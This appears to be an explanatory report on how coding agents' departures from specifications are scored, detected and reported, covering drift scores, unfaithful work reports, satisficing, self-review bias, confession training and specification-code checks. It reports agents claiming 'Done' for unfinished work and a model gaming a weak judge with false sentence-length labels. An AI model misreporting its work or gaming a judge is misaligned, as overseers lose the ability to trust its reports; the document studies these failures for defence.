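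Looking at only a short period can also miss a gradual departure from the specification. Suppose the export first takes 1.5 seconds for 100,000 orders, and each later change adds 0.1 seconds. The sixth change takes it to 2.1 seconds, past the two-second limit. If each change were checked separately, only the sixth would fail, though it slowed the export no more than the first did.

The two studies from Meta and Grabowski's system show how far the choices can differ.

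| | Baseline | Silence | Weight | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | The user's instructions and intent | Unrequested edits count | Present or absent | A session |
| Maddila and colleagues | Inferred intent | Only risky or clearly out-of-scope additions count | By severity | One change |
| Grabowski | Text amended with the code | A file with no specification counts | Blocks or warns | One commit |

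### Ranking two faulty exports

These choices can reverse a ranking. Suppose two agents each write the shop's export. Output A does everything the shop asked for except sort the rows. Output B does all of it, but its agent also deleted a module that no other file in the program used.

Of the seven items in the shop's list, six describe the export itself and the seventh is that nothing else changes. A simple drift score gives each item a weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the weights of the items that fail:

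D(*o*) = Σ *w*ᵢ *f*ᵢ(*o*)

where *f*ᵢ(*o*) is 1 if output *o* fails item *i* and 0 if it meets it. Counting failed features gives the six export items a weight of 1 and leaves out the seventh, so A scores 1 and B scores 0. Counting all seven items equally gives a tie.

Weighting by risk gives a third answer. The missing sort will certainly be a nuisance, but someone can sort the rows in a spreadsheet for perhaps £10 in staff time. The deleted module is probably useless, but suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the shop's accountant runs it once a year from another computer, and that losing it would cost £2,000 in late tax work. The expected cost of deleting it is £100.

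| Score | Output A | Output B | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed features, out of six | 1 | 0 | A |
| Failed items, out of seven | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Expected cost | £10 | £100 | B |

The last result depends on the 5 per cent guess. B is worse only if the chance that somebody needs the module is above 10/2,000, or 0.5 per cent, and the shop can't tell from the code alone whether it is.

Applying the rule from Maddila and colleagues to Output B also requires a judgement about the deleted module. They list deleting functionality among the severe changes that put work in their worst category, so B belongs there if the module counts as functionality. If it counts as dead code, a judge might consider the deletion a helpful tidy-up and not penalise it.

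Neither export conforms, because A breaks "sort by date" and B breaks "Don't change anything else". The shop doesn't need a ranking to decide that. A ranking helps when the shop has more faulty work than it can check at once and must decide what to check first. Even a rough estimate of risk is better for this than a count of features, because the count gives B a perfect score and nobody would look for the missing module.

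## Scoring how far a change departs from what was asked

Meta shows some of its programmers a drift score for code changes that AI agents wrote. The score comes from ARCTIC, the code review system that Maddila and colleagues built. Scores run from 0, for a change that does what the developer wanted, to 100, for one that meets none of the developer's aims or does serious damage.

### From a conversation to a score

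ARCTIC calculates the score in four steps:

1. A model infers the developer's intent from the conversation with the agent, the change's title, summary and test plan, any plan the agent wrote, and linked documents such as project requirements. It doesn't see the code.
2. A model describes the code change in a numbered list (backtranslation again). It doesn't see the summary, the test plan or the conversation, because the first step has already used them.
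3. A model compares the two texts. It decides whether the change meets each intent fully, partly or not at all, and looks for unrequested changes that are risky or clearly out of scope.
4. The same model puts the change in one of five buckets and gives it a score from 0 to 100.

Maddila and colleagues tested this on 118 changes that people had scored with the same rubric. The table compares those people's ratings with the model's. The model's counts follow from the precision and recall that the paper reports for each bucket.

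| Bucket | Score | Intents met | People's ratings | Model's ratings | Both agree | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect alignment | 0–10 | All | 24 | 21 | 20 | 0.889 |
| Minor drift | 11–25 | All, with trivial deviations | 18 | 24 | 14 | 0.667 |
| Moderate drift | 26–50 | Most, some only partly | 20 | 21 | 7 | 0.341 |
| Significant drift | 51–75 | Only some | 25 | 19 | 9 | 0.409 |
| Major drift | 76–100 | None | 31 | 33 | 26 | 0.812 |

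A harmful unrequested change can also put work in one of the three worst buckets. The model chose the same bucket as people for 64.4 per cent of the changes, and its score was off by 10.31 points on average. It agreed with people well at both ends of the scale, but on only 16 of the 45 changes they had rated as moderate or significant drift.

The shop's unsorted export shows why scores in the middle of the scale are hard to assign. If the first step lists "put the orders in date order" as a separate intent, the export fails that intent completely, which could count as significant drift. If the first step lists "export recent orders, sorted by date" as a single intent, the export partly meets it, which sounds more like moderate drift. The same code could score 40 or 60 depending on how a model grouped the shop's words.

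### How 64 per cent can become 0.907

Maddila and colleagues describe the agreement with people as near-perfect because quadratic weighted kappa was 0.907. Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike. The weighted version makes a disagreement count for more when the two ratings are further apart:

κ = 1 − Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*O*ᵢⱼ / Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*E*ᵢⱼ, with *w*ᵢⱼ = (*i* − *j*)² / (*k* − 1)²

Here *O*ᵢⱼ is the share of changes that people put in bucket *i* and the model put in bucket *j*. *E*ᵢⱼ is the share expected if the two sets of ratings were unrelated, and *k* is the number of buckets. With five buckets, the penalty is 1/16 for ratings one bucket apart, 4/16 for ratings two apart, and the maximum of 1 when one rating is perfect alignment and the other is major drift.

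The model missed the right bucket 42 times. If it was always out by one, the observed disagreement is

(42 / 118) × (1 / 16) = 0.022

From the counts in the table, the disagreement expected by chance is 0.273. If all 42 misses were by one bucket, kappa would be 1 − 0.022/0.273, or about 0.92. If 40 were by one bucket and two were by two buckets, kappa would be 0.907, as reported. The same split gives the reported linear weighted kappa of 0.776, in which a miss by one bucket counts as a quarter of the maximum disagreement. No other split of the 42 misses fits, so the model never confused changes at opposite ends of the scale.

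But quadratic kappa penalizes near misses very lightly. A scorer that put all 118 changes in a bucket next to the right one could still get a kappa of about 0.76, which is "substantial" agreement by the conventional labels in *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), a paper on marking essays. A kappa of 0.907 is good evidence that ARCTIC can sort changes roughly from best to worst, which would help the shop decide what to check first. It doesn't show that the model can tell neighbouring buckets apart.

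The weights also assume that the buckets are equally spaced, which *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (2015) mentions as an objection for human ratings in general. ARCTIC's best bucket covers 11 points, while its three worst cover 25 each. Confusing perfect alignment with minor drift is penalized as much as confusing moderate with significant drift, although the first error may not matter to anyone and the second could decide whether the change passes.

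### A benchmark with unusually many bad changes

Maddila and colleagues balanced the benchmark so that every bucket had at least 18 changes. Without that, they could hardly have measured performance in the rarer buckets. But nearly half of the 118 changes show significant or major drift, while in Nanda and colleagues' earlier study of Meta's sessions, judges flagged drift of any kind in less than a quarter of them.

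*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that weighted kappa can change with the mix of cases even when the rater doesn't. Suppose that of every 100 changes in ordinary use, 80 were perfectly aligned and 10, 5, 3 and 2 fell into the other buckets, from minor to major drift. If the model made the same kinds of mistake in each bucket as before, its exact agreement would rise to about 79 per cent because more cases would be easy, but its kappa would fall to between 0.76 and 0.87, depending on which changes the two larger misses involved.

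Kappa can be almost useless when nearly all the ratings are the same, as with the human grades of answers against OpenAI's rules. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal reasoning in court judgments, reports a quadratic kappa of −0.11 for one set of ratings, although the raters agreed exactly 78.6 per cent of the time and were never more than one point apart. A team that wants to compare ARCTIC's 0.907 with a figure from its own code would need to know the mix of changes used to calculate each.

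### Where to put the pass line

A team might pass any change that scores 50 or less, which puts the cutoff between the two buckets the model distinguishes worst. Based on the figures in the table, this rule would have passed 9 to 11 of the 56 changes that people rated as significant or major drift, including at least 9 of the 25 rated as significant. It would have stopped 5 to 7 of the other 62 changes.

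The model's scores are off by about 10 points on average, so it can misclassify changes near any cutoff. With a cutoff of 50, a change that people would score at 55 could easily get 45 from the model. Lowering the cutoff to 48 wouldn't help much, since it would only change which borderline cases the model gets wrong.

A line at 25 fits the rubric better, because moderate drift already means that some intents are only partly met. It would have passed 6 to 8 of the 76 changes that people rated as moderate or worse, and stopped 3 to 5 of the 42 better ones. The score is safest to use at its extremes. People agreed on 20 of the 21 changes that the model called perfectly aligned. The shop could pass those 21, send back the 33 that the model put in the worst bucket, and have someone read the 64 in between. That would be a lot of reading, but the middle group would probably be smaller in a shop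 with fewer bad changes than the benchmark.

### Intent is a different baseline from a specification

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a change conforms to a written specification. Maddila and colleagues define intent as the reason for a change. In their example, a summary of the code would mention a 5-second timeout on calls to an outside service, while the intent is to stop the program from hanging when that service doesn't respond. A 60-second timeout would arguably serve this intent too. If the specification required 5 seconds, the longer timeout would violate the specification but could still get a low drift score.

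The inferred intent can also be wrong. On a separate set of 121 changes, 88.0 per cent of the model's listed intents matched one a researcher had written down, and the model found 87.6 per cent of the researcher's intents. The third step doesn't check for intents the model missed, so drift from them goes undetected, and good code looks incomplete when the model has invented an intent. If a change had three intents and the model had an independent 87.6 per cent chance of finding each, it would find all three about two thirds of the time.

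These figures may overstate the model's performance, because another model decided which intents matched and a similarity of only 0.5 counted as a match. Of the 112 programmers who rated an inferred intent, 101 gave it a thumbs-up, but a programmer who reads a plausible summary may not notice that it omits a constraint.

More seriously, the agent can influence the baseline. The model infers intent partly from the agent's replies and plans, and sometimes from a title and summary the agent wrote. If the agent built a 60-minute login session instead of a 30-minute one and described the change as "Set session expiry to 60 minutes", the model might infer that the developer wanted 60. Maddila and colleagues hide the code from the first step to avoid circular reasoning, but this doesn't help if the agent has already described the code in words.

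The human ratings don't settle how much this matters, because Maddila and colleagues don't specify whether the raters compared each change with the developer's actual request or with the intent the model inferred. If they used the inferred intent, a mistake in that inference would affect both ratings in the same way and wouldn't show up as disagreement.

They also do not report any measure of agreement between human annotators on drift, so it is hard to know how well any model could do. If two people often differ by a bucket, the model's 42 misses may be no worse than a second person's. The reference ratings might also reflect one person's habits. Other studies suggest that people can disagree considerably on such questions. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), three experts sorted 60 code review comments into bugs, valid suggestions and noise, and agreement between pairs ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. *Can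 Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses "drift" for a kind of memory failure. Its two annotators agreed on whether a failure was drift 83.3 per cent of the time, but kappa was only 0.43.

### What happened when authors saw their score

Maddila and colleagues also studied whether showing the score led programmers to improve their code. They took 247 pairs of consecutive versions of the same change and kept the 193 in which the first version scored above 25 and the intent stayed roughly the same. The score fell by an average of 11.82 points from the first version to the second.

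Part of that fall probably comes from how the researchers selected the first versions. They kept only those with high scores, which must have included some that the model had scored too high by chance. Those would tend to score lower the second time even if the code hadn't changed.

The comparison between authors is more informative. The score fell by 5.76 points more for the 94 changes whose authors had seen it than for the other 99. A one-sided test gave *p* = 0.026, and a rank test, which is less sensitive to extreme values, gave *p* = 0.063. A two-sided version of the first test would give a *p*-value just above 0.05, with a 95 per cent interval from about zero to 11.5 points. The authors had also chosen whether to use the new interface that displayed the score, and people who try a new review tool may be more careful anyway, as Maddila and colleagues acknowledge.

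An author can also lower the score without fixing the code, by rewriting the title and summary until the inferred intent fits it. The researchers excluded pairs whose intent had clearly changed, but "expire after 30 minutes" and "expire after 60 minutes" might well look similar enough to stay in. Zhao and colleagues connect their results on visible tests to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being reliable once people or systems aim at it. The same concern applies here, because authors were trying to lower the same score that was used to judge whether their code had improved. An independent check, such as people rating both versions without seeing the scores, would be more convincing.

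ARCTIC also lets some authors submit changes without first getting a colleague's review, if the drift is low and a separate component finds nothing that needs attention. Maddila and colleagues report that nobody has attributed a defect to any of these changes, but they don't report how many there were. Programmers later reverted 0.33 per cent of them, compared with 0.17 per cent of ordinary changes. A rate of 0.33 per cent implies at least about 300 changes, and if there were only 300, the true defect rate could still be as high as 1 per cent.

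The doubled revert rate is equally hard to interpret without knowing the number of changes. If there were only about 300, it would mean a single revert, which could easily be chance, but with tens of thousands it would be a warning, particularly since ARCTIC had selected these changes as the safer ones.

### Scores with other baselines

A drift score doesn't need an inferred intent if the researchers fix the goal in advance. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a simulated investment fund with a stated goal, such as minimising emissions. News stories and emails then pushed the agents towards a different goal, such as profit. The researchers had already sorted the stocks into those that suited each goal, so they could calculate drift from the purchases:

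drift = max(0, φ_b − φ_e)

Here φ_b is the share of the available money that an agent puts into suitable stocks in an ordinary run, and φ_e is the share under pressure. If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the drift is 0.2. A second score covers inaction, when an agent fails to sell stocks left over from an earlier, temporary goal.

The score doesn't depend on guessing what the agent was supposed to do or on a model's judgment of the result. It has a small bias because Arike and colleagues set negative values to zero before averaging over 20 runs. An agent that did slightly better than its baseline in half the runs and slightly worse in the other half would therefore appear to drift. The larger limitation is that the score relies on every purchase suiting one goal or the other, whereas edits to a shop's program aren't already sorted by the goal they serve.

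Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 changes from five coding agents against the description that came with each one. Their score, from 0 to 1, is a weighted sum of three simple checks:

*s* = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The formula checks whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed, whether the kinds of file it mentions, such as tests, changed, and whether its wording fits the type of task. It can catch a description that mentions new tests when no test file has changed, but it would miss a description of the shop's export as "sorted by date" when the rows are in no order, because none of the three checks covers what the code does.

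Gong and colleagues do report human agreement, with a kappa of 0.892 between two of them who labelled 600 changes as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. They then counted the partially aligned changes as aligned and flagged any change that scored below 0.61. Flags were right 74.2 per cent of the time and caught 54.8 per cent of the misaligned changes, which works out at 23 out of 42. The score therefore missed nearly half of the clear cases of misalignment, even with the partially aligned changes left out of that group.

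In the full set, the score flagged 1.7 per cent of the changes. An alternative that compared the texts using a language model's numerical representations of them flagged 60 per cent, but only 8.3 per cent of its flags in the labelled sample were correct. A reported rate of disagreement between agents' descriptions and code is therefore of little use without validation of the method that produced it.

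Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, scored only unneeded edits. They took 7,660 successful patches by 18 models, undid one block of changed lines at a time, and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, the block counted as unneeded. The score is

necessity = needed blocks / all blocks

In the shop's second faulty export, this would catch the deleted module, which counting failed features missed. The export would still work with the module restored, so the deletion would count as unneeded.

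The verdicts depend heavily on the tests, though. On SWE-bench Verified, the method classed 33 per cent of the code blocks in human developers' own patches as unneeded. That figure fell to 3 per cent when Goel and colleagues added a stricter check, which also counts a block as needed if it changes the program's behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch. Agents scored 2.3 percentage points better than developers with the tests alone, but 4.5 points worse with the added check. The added check favours developers because it uses their patches as the standard, and neither result shows whether agents or developers make more unneeded edits.

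Removing the flagged blocks automatically would also be risky. Goel and colleagues tried this on 2,495 patches, using only tests that an agent could see. By their stricter standard, fewer than half of the removed blocks were unneeded, and about 11 per cent of the patches stopped solving the task. Most of the wrongly removed blocks handled cases that no visible test covered. A line in the shop's export that handles a missing date could be removed for the same reason. The shop would do better to ask about each flagged edit before undoing it.

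## Asking the agent where it departed from the specification

The agent that made the edits usually ends its work with a report, but these reports are often wrong. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37 per cent).

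Most false claims don't involve invented work. In one case that a user challenged, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong branch of a shared repository and reported "Done". The pull request it was supposed to update hadn't changed. Asking for a careful check doesn't guarantee a better answer. In a session from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a developer asked an agent to verify a task again, item by item. The agent reported that all ten items were complete, and the developer then hit an error about a missing database column.

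An agent's admissions seem more reliable than its claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents had to build or improve other agents, nine final reports made claims that the records didn't support, and all nine said the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. The numbers are small, but they suggest the shop should take an admission seriously, though getting one is harder.

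A checker can compare a report with the agent's records. When Yang, He and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra both, along with guidance based on common kinds of false claim, it caught 87 per cent of the false claims, and 91 per cent of its flags were right. When simply asked to find false claims, it caught 60 per cent. However, the records can only show what an agent did, not whether its reading of a requirement was acceptable.

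### Settling for less than the requirement

Wang and Zhang study cases in which an agent thinks of a way to meet a requirement and then does something else. Specification satisficing, as they call it, has three conditions:

1. The agent considers a choice that meets the requirement.
2. It commits to another choice it has considered, which doesn't meet the requirement as the task description states it.
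3. It accepts the second choice, because that choice does meet the requirement under the agent's own premises.

Let D be the task description, B the agent's premises when it decides, and *r* the requirement. With *a*⁺ for the first choice and *a*° for the second, the conditions follow the form of the satisfaction argument:

D, *a*⁺ ⊢ *r*
D, *a*° ⊬ *r*
B, *a*° ⊢ *r*

The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Under the first condition, an agent that never thought of a conforming design has made a mistake but hasn't satisficed.

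The agent's reason consists of the premises in B that don't follow from D. Wang and Zhang sort these reasons into four kinds, which the shop's export can illustrate.

| Kind of reason | What the agent concludes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Reinterpretation | The requirement has another reading | "Cancelled" means cancelled before payment |
| Narrowed scope | Some cases it covers won't arise | No month has over 10,000 orders, so the file can stop there |
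| Lowered standard | A weaker version is good enough | Grouping the rows by week is close enough to sorting by date |
| Perceived conflict | It clashes with another requirement and can give way | Sorting would slow the export, so the rows can stay unsorted |

The case about "preserving structured fields" is a reinterpretation by the agent. Suppose a record has a good field *a* and two fields, *b* and *c*, that failed to convert. New data arrives with a correct value for *b* and a different value for *a*. The ordinary reading is that *a* should stay as it is.

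The agent's first design updated only the failed fields. The agent dropped this design because *c*, which the new data didn't cover, would have lost its original error message. The task didn't require keeping that message, but the agent tried to keep it anyway. It merged all the original input with all the new data, which kept the error for *c* but also overwrote *a*. It adopted the looser reading of "preserving" as it switched to this second design.

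The agent could have preserved both *a* and the error message by keeping the original input and applying the new data only to the failed fields.

### Why self-review misses it

The usual remedy, telling an agent to review its work and fix any mistakes, can fail because the agent still holds the premise that made its choice acceptable. If it has decided that "preserving" means "still there", it can reread the requirement, look at its code and honestly conclude that the two match.

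Reviewing in the same conversation adds another bias. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write patches for SWE-bench issues and rate how likely the patches were to be correct. The chance that a patch that passed the tests was rated above one that failed was 0.99 when the patch appeared in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the model rated it one turn after writing it, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in the same answer. The ratings rose mostly for the incorrect patches.

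Stating who wrote a patch made little difference. In a related test on insecure code, naming the author typically changed a model's rating by no more than half a point out of ten. The bias appeared when the patch was in the model's own part of the conversation, so moving the patch to a new conversation largely avoids it. A team that tested its reviewer only on another model's code could easily miss the bias, because the scores then stayed at 0.99 in every arrangement.

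A fresh conversation doesn't make the model a good judge, though. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave patches for 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks to separate reviewers running on the same model that wrote them. The GPT-5.2-Codex reviewers estimated an average 73 per cent chance of success, but only 35 per cent of the patches passed. Flawed tests can't explain the whole gap, because even if the roughly 30 per cent of tasks that OpenAI considers broken had all rejected correct patches, the true rate would be at most 65 per cent. On Khullar and colleagues' measure, these reviewers scored 0.58, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the 0.99 surely isn't typical of harder work.

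Telling the reviewers to look for bugs rather than confirm correctness reduced their overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell about equally for good and bad patches, so it became more cautious without getting better at telling them apart. Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to get better at this, with its score rising from 0.55 to 0.64, but with 100 tasks, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

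Models may also be able to identify more errors than they report in an ordinary review. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), they often corrected an error that came from someone else but left the same error in their own output. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that adding the word "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89 per cent. Changing how an agent is asked about its work might therefore help it identify more departures from the specification.

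### Asking for departures instead of mistakes

Wang and Zhang's remedy, SATISFIX, prompts the agent to report its choices without asking whether they are wrong. It does this just before the agent writes code, when the agent has made many of its decisions but hasn't built anything on them.

1. A message that claims to come from the task's maintainers tells the agent that they may revise the description. It asks where the agent concluded that it could handle a requirement differently from what the task states. For each place, the agent gives the requirement, its choice and its reason.
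2. The next message admits that the first one didn't come from the maintainers, apologises, and confirms that the task hasn't changed. It repeats the description and asks for alternatives to each reported choice and a plan for checking it. The agent isn't supposed to settle anything yet.
3. A final message tells the agent to carry out the plan, keep or change each choice, and complete the task.

The first message makes the agent an adviser on the specification's wording, which gives it a reason to mention every place where the plan and the text differ. As a developer, it would have nothing to report about a choice it considered acceptable. In the example, the agent called its merge the simplest implementation and reported that it "violates a strict reading" of the requirement. When it checked the choice again, it took "preserving" to mean leaving the good fields alone. The new code passed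 all 69 tests, including the two that the merge had failed.

Wang and Zhang compared SATISFIX with three self-review methods on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks. They ran GPT-5.6-Luna four times with each method.

| Method | What the agent does | Tasks passed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Completes the task as usual | 44.25% | $0.64 |
| DeCRIM | Checks its output against each requirement | 44.25% | $0.65 |
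| ProgCo | Writes and runs a program to verify its output | 46.24% | $0.81 |
| Self-Refine | Criticises and revises its output over several rounds | 46.24% | $2.02 |
| SATISFIX | Reports its departures, then rechecks them | 50.22% | $0.90 |

Having the agent go through the requirements one by one produced no improvement. The agent was checking its own work using its own reading of each requirement, so this result doesn't discredit checklists in general.

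SATISFIX passed about seven more tasks than the ordinary agent. That is about three times the standard error estimated from the variation between runs, so it probably isn't luck. The lead over Self-Refine is less certain, at about 1.7 standard errors. DeepSeek V4 Flash improved from 53.3 to 57.1 per cent and Qwen3.8-27B from 42.3 to 47.8. On the hard subset of SWE-bench Pro, all five models that Wang and Zhang tried passed between two and six more of the 51 tasks.

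They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, using GPT-5.6-Luna. With the full method, the agent passed 56 tasks (49.6 per cent). When they asked about departures directly, without the advisor role, it passed 49 (43.4 per cent), the same as the ordinary agent. It passed 54 with the role but no recheck, and 50 with an ordinary request to look for mistakes. Each figure comes from a single run, and results typically varied by about three tasks between runs. The advisor role probably matters, but a difference of two tasks is weak evidence that the recheck does.

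As expected, the gain from SATISFIX appeared mainly on tasks where the agent reported satisficing. GPT-5.6-Luna reported at least one case in 61 of the 113 tasks. SATISFIX passed 55.7 per cent of those tasks and the ordinary agent 47.1 per cent, compared with 42.3 and 40.9 per cent of the rest. DeepSeek V4 Flash reported such cases in 105 tasks. Its pass rate was higher with SATISFIX than without it when it had reconsidered one or two cases, but lower when it had reconsidered three or more (44.4 per cent against 54.2). The last group had only 36 tasks, so the lower rate may be due to chance, but reopening many decisions at once could plausibly do harm.

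### A reported departure may not be one

Wang and Zhang's counts of 61 and 105 are of tasks with reports, including cases in which the agent was still undecided. The labels describe what the report contained, not whether the finished code met the requirement. The ordinary agent passed nearly half of the tasks in which GPT-5.6-Luna reported satisficing. That agent may have chosen differently in its runs, but some of the reported choices were probably harmless.

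Two AI agents, one running on Claude Opus 5 and the other on GPT-5.6-Sol, labelled the reports. An author settled only their disagreements, so nobody corrected any mistake that both agents made.

The false message is a more awkward problem. Wang and Zhang retract it, but they didn't measure whether it affects how the agent treats later messages. A model that recognised the trick might also stop responding to it. The shop wrote the specification and can revise it, so it could ask the agent, without deception, which sentences it would change and why. The shop could then decide whether each departure is acceptable, since only it knows what the text was supposed to mean. Wang and Zhang didn't test this version.

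### Training models to confess

Developers can also train a model to admit when it hasn't complied. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a confession after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and records any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate model rewards the confession only for honesty, and an admission never lowers the reward for the main answer.

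In one example, the user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence but didn't get the lengths right, apparently to satisfy a judge that was bad at counting. It then admitted in its confession that it had failed. As training against this judge continued, the main answers deceived it more often, much as agents can raise their scores on tests they can see without doing the job. The confessions became more accurate, even though the same weak model was judging them.

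Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model that deceives the judge in its answer might still confess honestly. If the model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the judge, trying to fool the judge earns more reward on average. In the confession, a lie might again work half the time, but an honest admission with evidence should convince the judge more often. The argument depends on the model knowing what it did and being able to show it.

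Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, OpenAI puts the probability that the model broke instructions and then failed to confess at 4.4 per cent. As worded, this is a share of all answers, not of the answers that broke instructions. If *v* is the share that broke them, the share of violations that went unconfessed is

0.044 / *v*

The model failed to report about 9 per cent of its violations if half the answers broke instructions, or 44 per cent if only one in ten did. The tests were meant to produce violations, so 9 per cent is probably closer, but the shop can't assume that its own agent would leave only 4.4 per cent of its violations unreported.

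Barak and colleagues found that models are more likely to fail to confess when they are confused than when they misbehave on purpose, with satisficing somewhere in between. An agent that had reinterpreted "preserving" could honestly mark the requirement as met. It would be most likely to reveal the problem in the list of judgement calls, and in Wang and Zhang's example the agent did call its choice "a judgment call".

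Models also admit to things they may not have done. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct confessed to four traits nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations, in 17.5 to 20 per cent of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5 per cent. Some of Llama's confessions could be true, since ordinary models sometimes invent citations, but the shop would still need to check an admission against the work before asking for a repair.

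An agent can't report a departure it hasn't noticed, however the question is worded. If it doesn't know that staff enter telephone cancellations as refunds, it could honestly report no departures even though the file includes those cancelled orders.

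## Keeping a specification and its code in agreement over time

Even if the shop's export passes every check and the agent reports no departures, that result holds only for the current versions of the specification and the program, and both will change. An agent tidying the database code may start storing dates in another time zone, or the shop may decide it wants 60 days of orders. The shop may also write a separate specification for returns that adds the status "returned". Returned orders would then appear in the file even though nobody had changed the export or its specification, and somebody would have to decide whether they count as cancelled.

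That last kind of change is the easiest to miss, because whoever checks the returns page has no reason to open the export's specification. One participant in the study by Agarwal and colleagues said that a small change "might be related to 10 other features". If each small change had an independent 3 per cent chance of contradicting each of ten other specifications, about a quarter of such changes would contradict at least one.

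### What programmers write down and keep

Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 people who write specifications for agents, eight of whom had built tools for the purpose. They also collected 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public GitHub repositories. They studied 266 active and fairly popular repositories more closely. Two tools, OpenSpec and Spec Kit, accounted for 89 per cent of the files in those 266.

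A model classified 1,000 documents from that sample. When the results were weighted to represent the whole sample, 77.6 per cent of documents contained implementation detail, meaning they described how to build something as well as what to build. Three quarters of those named specific classes, functions, file paths, data structures or library versions.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that such detail makes a specification go stale sooner, because names change when programmers reorganise code, even if the program still does the same thing. If the shop's text required the export to call `get_orders`, renaming that function would make the text wrong without changing the CSV file. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how quickly specifications went stale. Only 18.5 per cent of the files had more than one recorded commit. That doesn't necessarily mean the rest were neglected, since many were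 records of finished changes that nobody was supposed to revise, and moving a file hid its earlier history. Leaving the detail out also has a drawback, since people often added it where the agent had done badly or couldn't have known something.

The people interviewed disagreed about what to keep. Some updated one living specification, some added a new document for every change, and a few discarded the specification once the code was finished. *When AI Writes the Code, Specifications Need an Exit Strategy*, an article by Eisele, describes repositories in which plans, designs and task lists have grown into a second system beside the code. Discarding a specification stops it going out of date, but leaves the next checker with no text to compare the code against. If a team keeps every old document, an agent may find last year's 30-day rule and follow it.

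Some participants built their own checks to catch later disagreements between the specification and the code. These checks were expensive, and they were unreliable when agents ran them. One participant's verify command worked about half the time.

### Links that stay intact

A common way to manage this is traceability, the practice of recording which design, code and tests belong to each requirement. Jarke (1998) distinguishes links from a requirement forward to the code from links back to the reasons for it, and notes that people understand the forward links much better. Even forward links can be missing. In *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022), researchers working with a company report that the lack of simple links between requirements and test cases delayed their project.

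A specification and its code can disagree even when the links between them are intact. While building a program with IBM Bob, a coding assistant, Eisele changed the shopping cart policy in the design from 30 to 90 days. Every requirement ID stayed connected, and the old tests still passed because the code and tests both still used 30 days.

A link normally records which requirement a test belongs to, but not which wording of the requirement the test was written for. A tool could store a fingerprint of the wording with each link and mark the link as doubtful when the wording changes. One of the tool makers in Agarwal and colleagues' study ties specifications to code with such fingerprints. A fingerprint would have flagged the change from 30 to 90 days. It would also flag a corrected comma, and wouldn't show whether the person who cleared the warning had updated the test.

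### Checks that use no model

Grabowski's Spec Growth Engine, which blocks a commit when the specification and code don't match, goes further than links. It divides a program into nodes, each with one specification file. The file lists what other nodes can rely on the node to do, its acceptance criteria (conditions the finished work must meet), the nodes it uses and the source files that belong to it. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) describes how the software compares these files with the code without calling a language model, so the same input always gives the same result. For each check, the last column below gives an invented problem with the shop's export that the check would miss.

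| Check | What the engine compares | What would still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Declared imports | Links between modules in the code with the dependencies each node lists | The export uses the orders module, as declared, but asks it for 60 days |
| File ownership | Source files with the files each node claims | The export's own file also contains code that changes invoices |
| Test evidence | Nodes marked "verified" with recorded test results | No test includes a telephone cancellation |
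| Promises to other nodes | The new wording of a promise with the last accepted wording | The orders module redefines "cancelled" in code, and its text stays the same |

The import check looks for mismatches in both directions, as Murphy and colleagues' comparison of a sketch with the code does. An undeclared link blocks the commit, but in the original design, a declared link that the code didn't use produced only a warning.

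The check on promises is deliberately cautious because the engine can't determine whether new wording means the same as the old. If another node relies on a promise, any rewording counts as breaking it. Until the change is approved, neither the node nor those that depend on the broken promise can become "verified". In one trial, a model shortened a specification from 55 lines to 50 and kept every promised operation, but the engine still classed the edit as a breaking change.

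For the languages it can read, the engine can therefore guarantee that modules use only the dependencies they declare, that finished nodes have passing tests on record, and that any rewording of a promise to another node has been approved. Programs that choose their dependencies while running need extra annotations. These checks don't establish that the code does what the specification's sentences mean.

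The cart policy shows a possible limit to this protection. A change to the specification makes the recorded test results out of date, so the tests have to run again. But if nobody had updated the tests, they would still expect 30 days, and the unchanged code would pass. The node could then become "verified" again unless somebody noticed that the tests no longer matched the specification.

### A small trial of the engine

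Grabowski's first paper contains only a worked example, adding discount codes to an online checkout. The second describes building a number-guessing game. A person directed the first version of the game, while models drafted the specifications and wrote the code. Its 43 tests and all the engine's checks passed.

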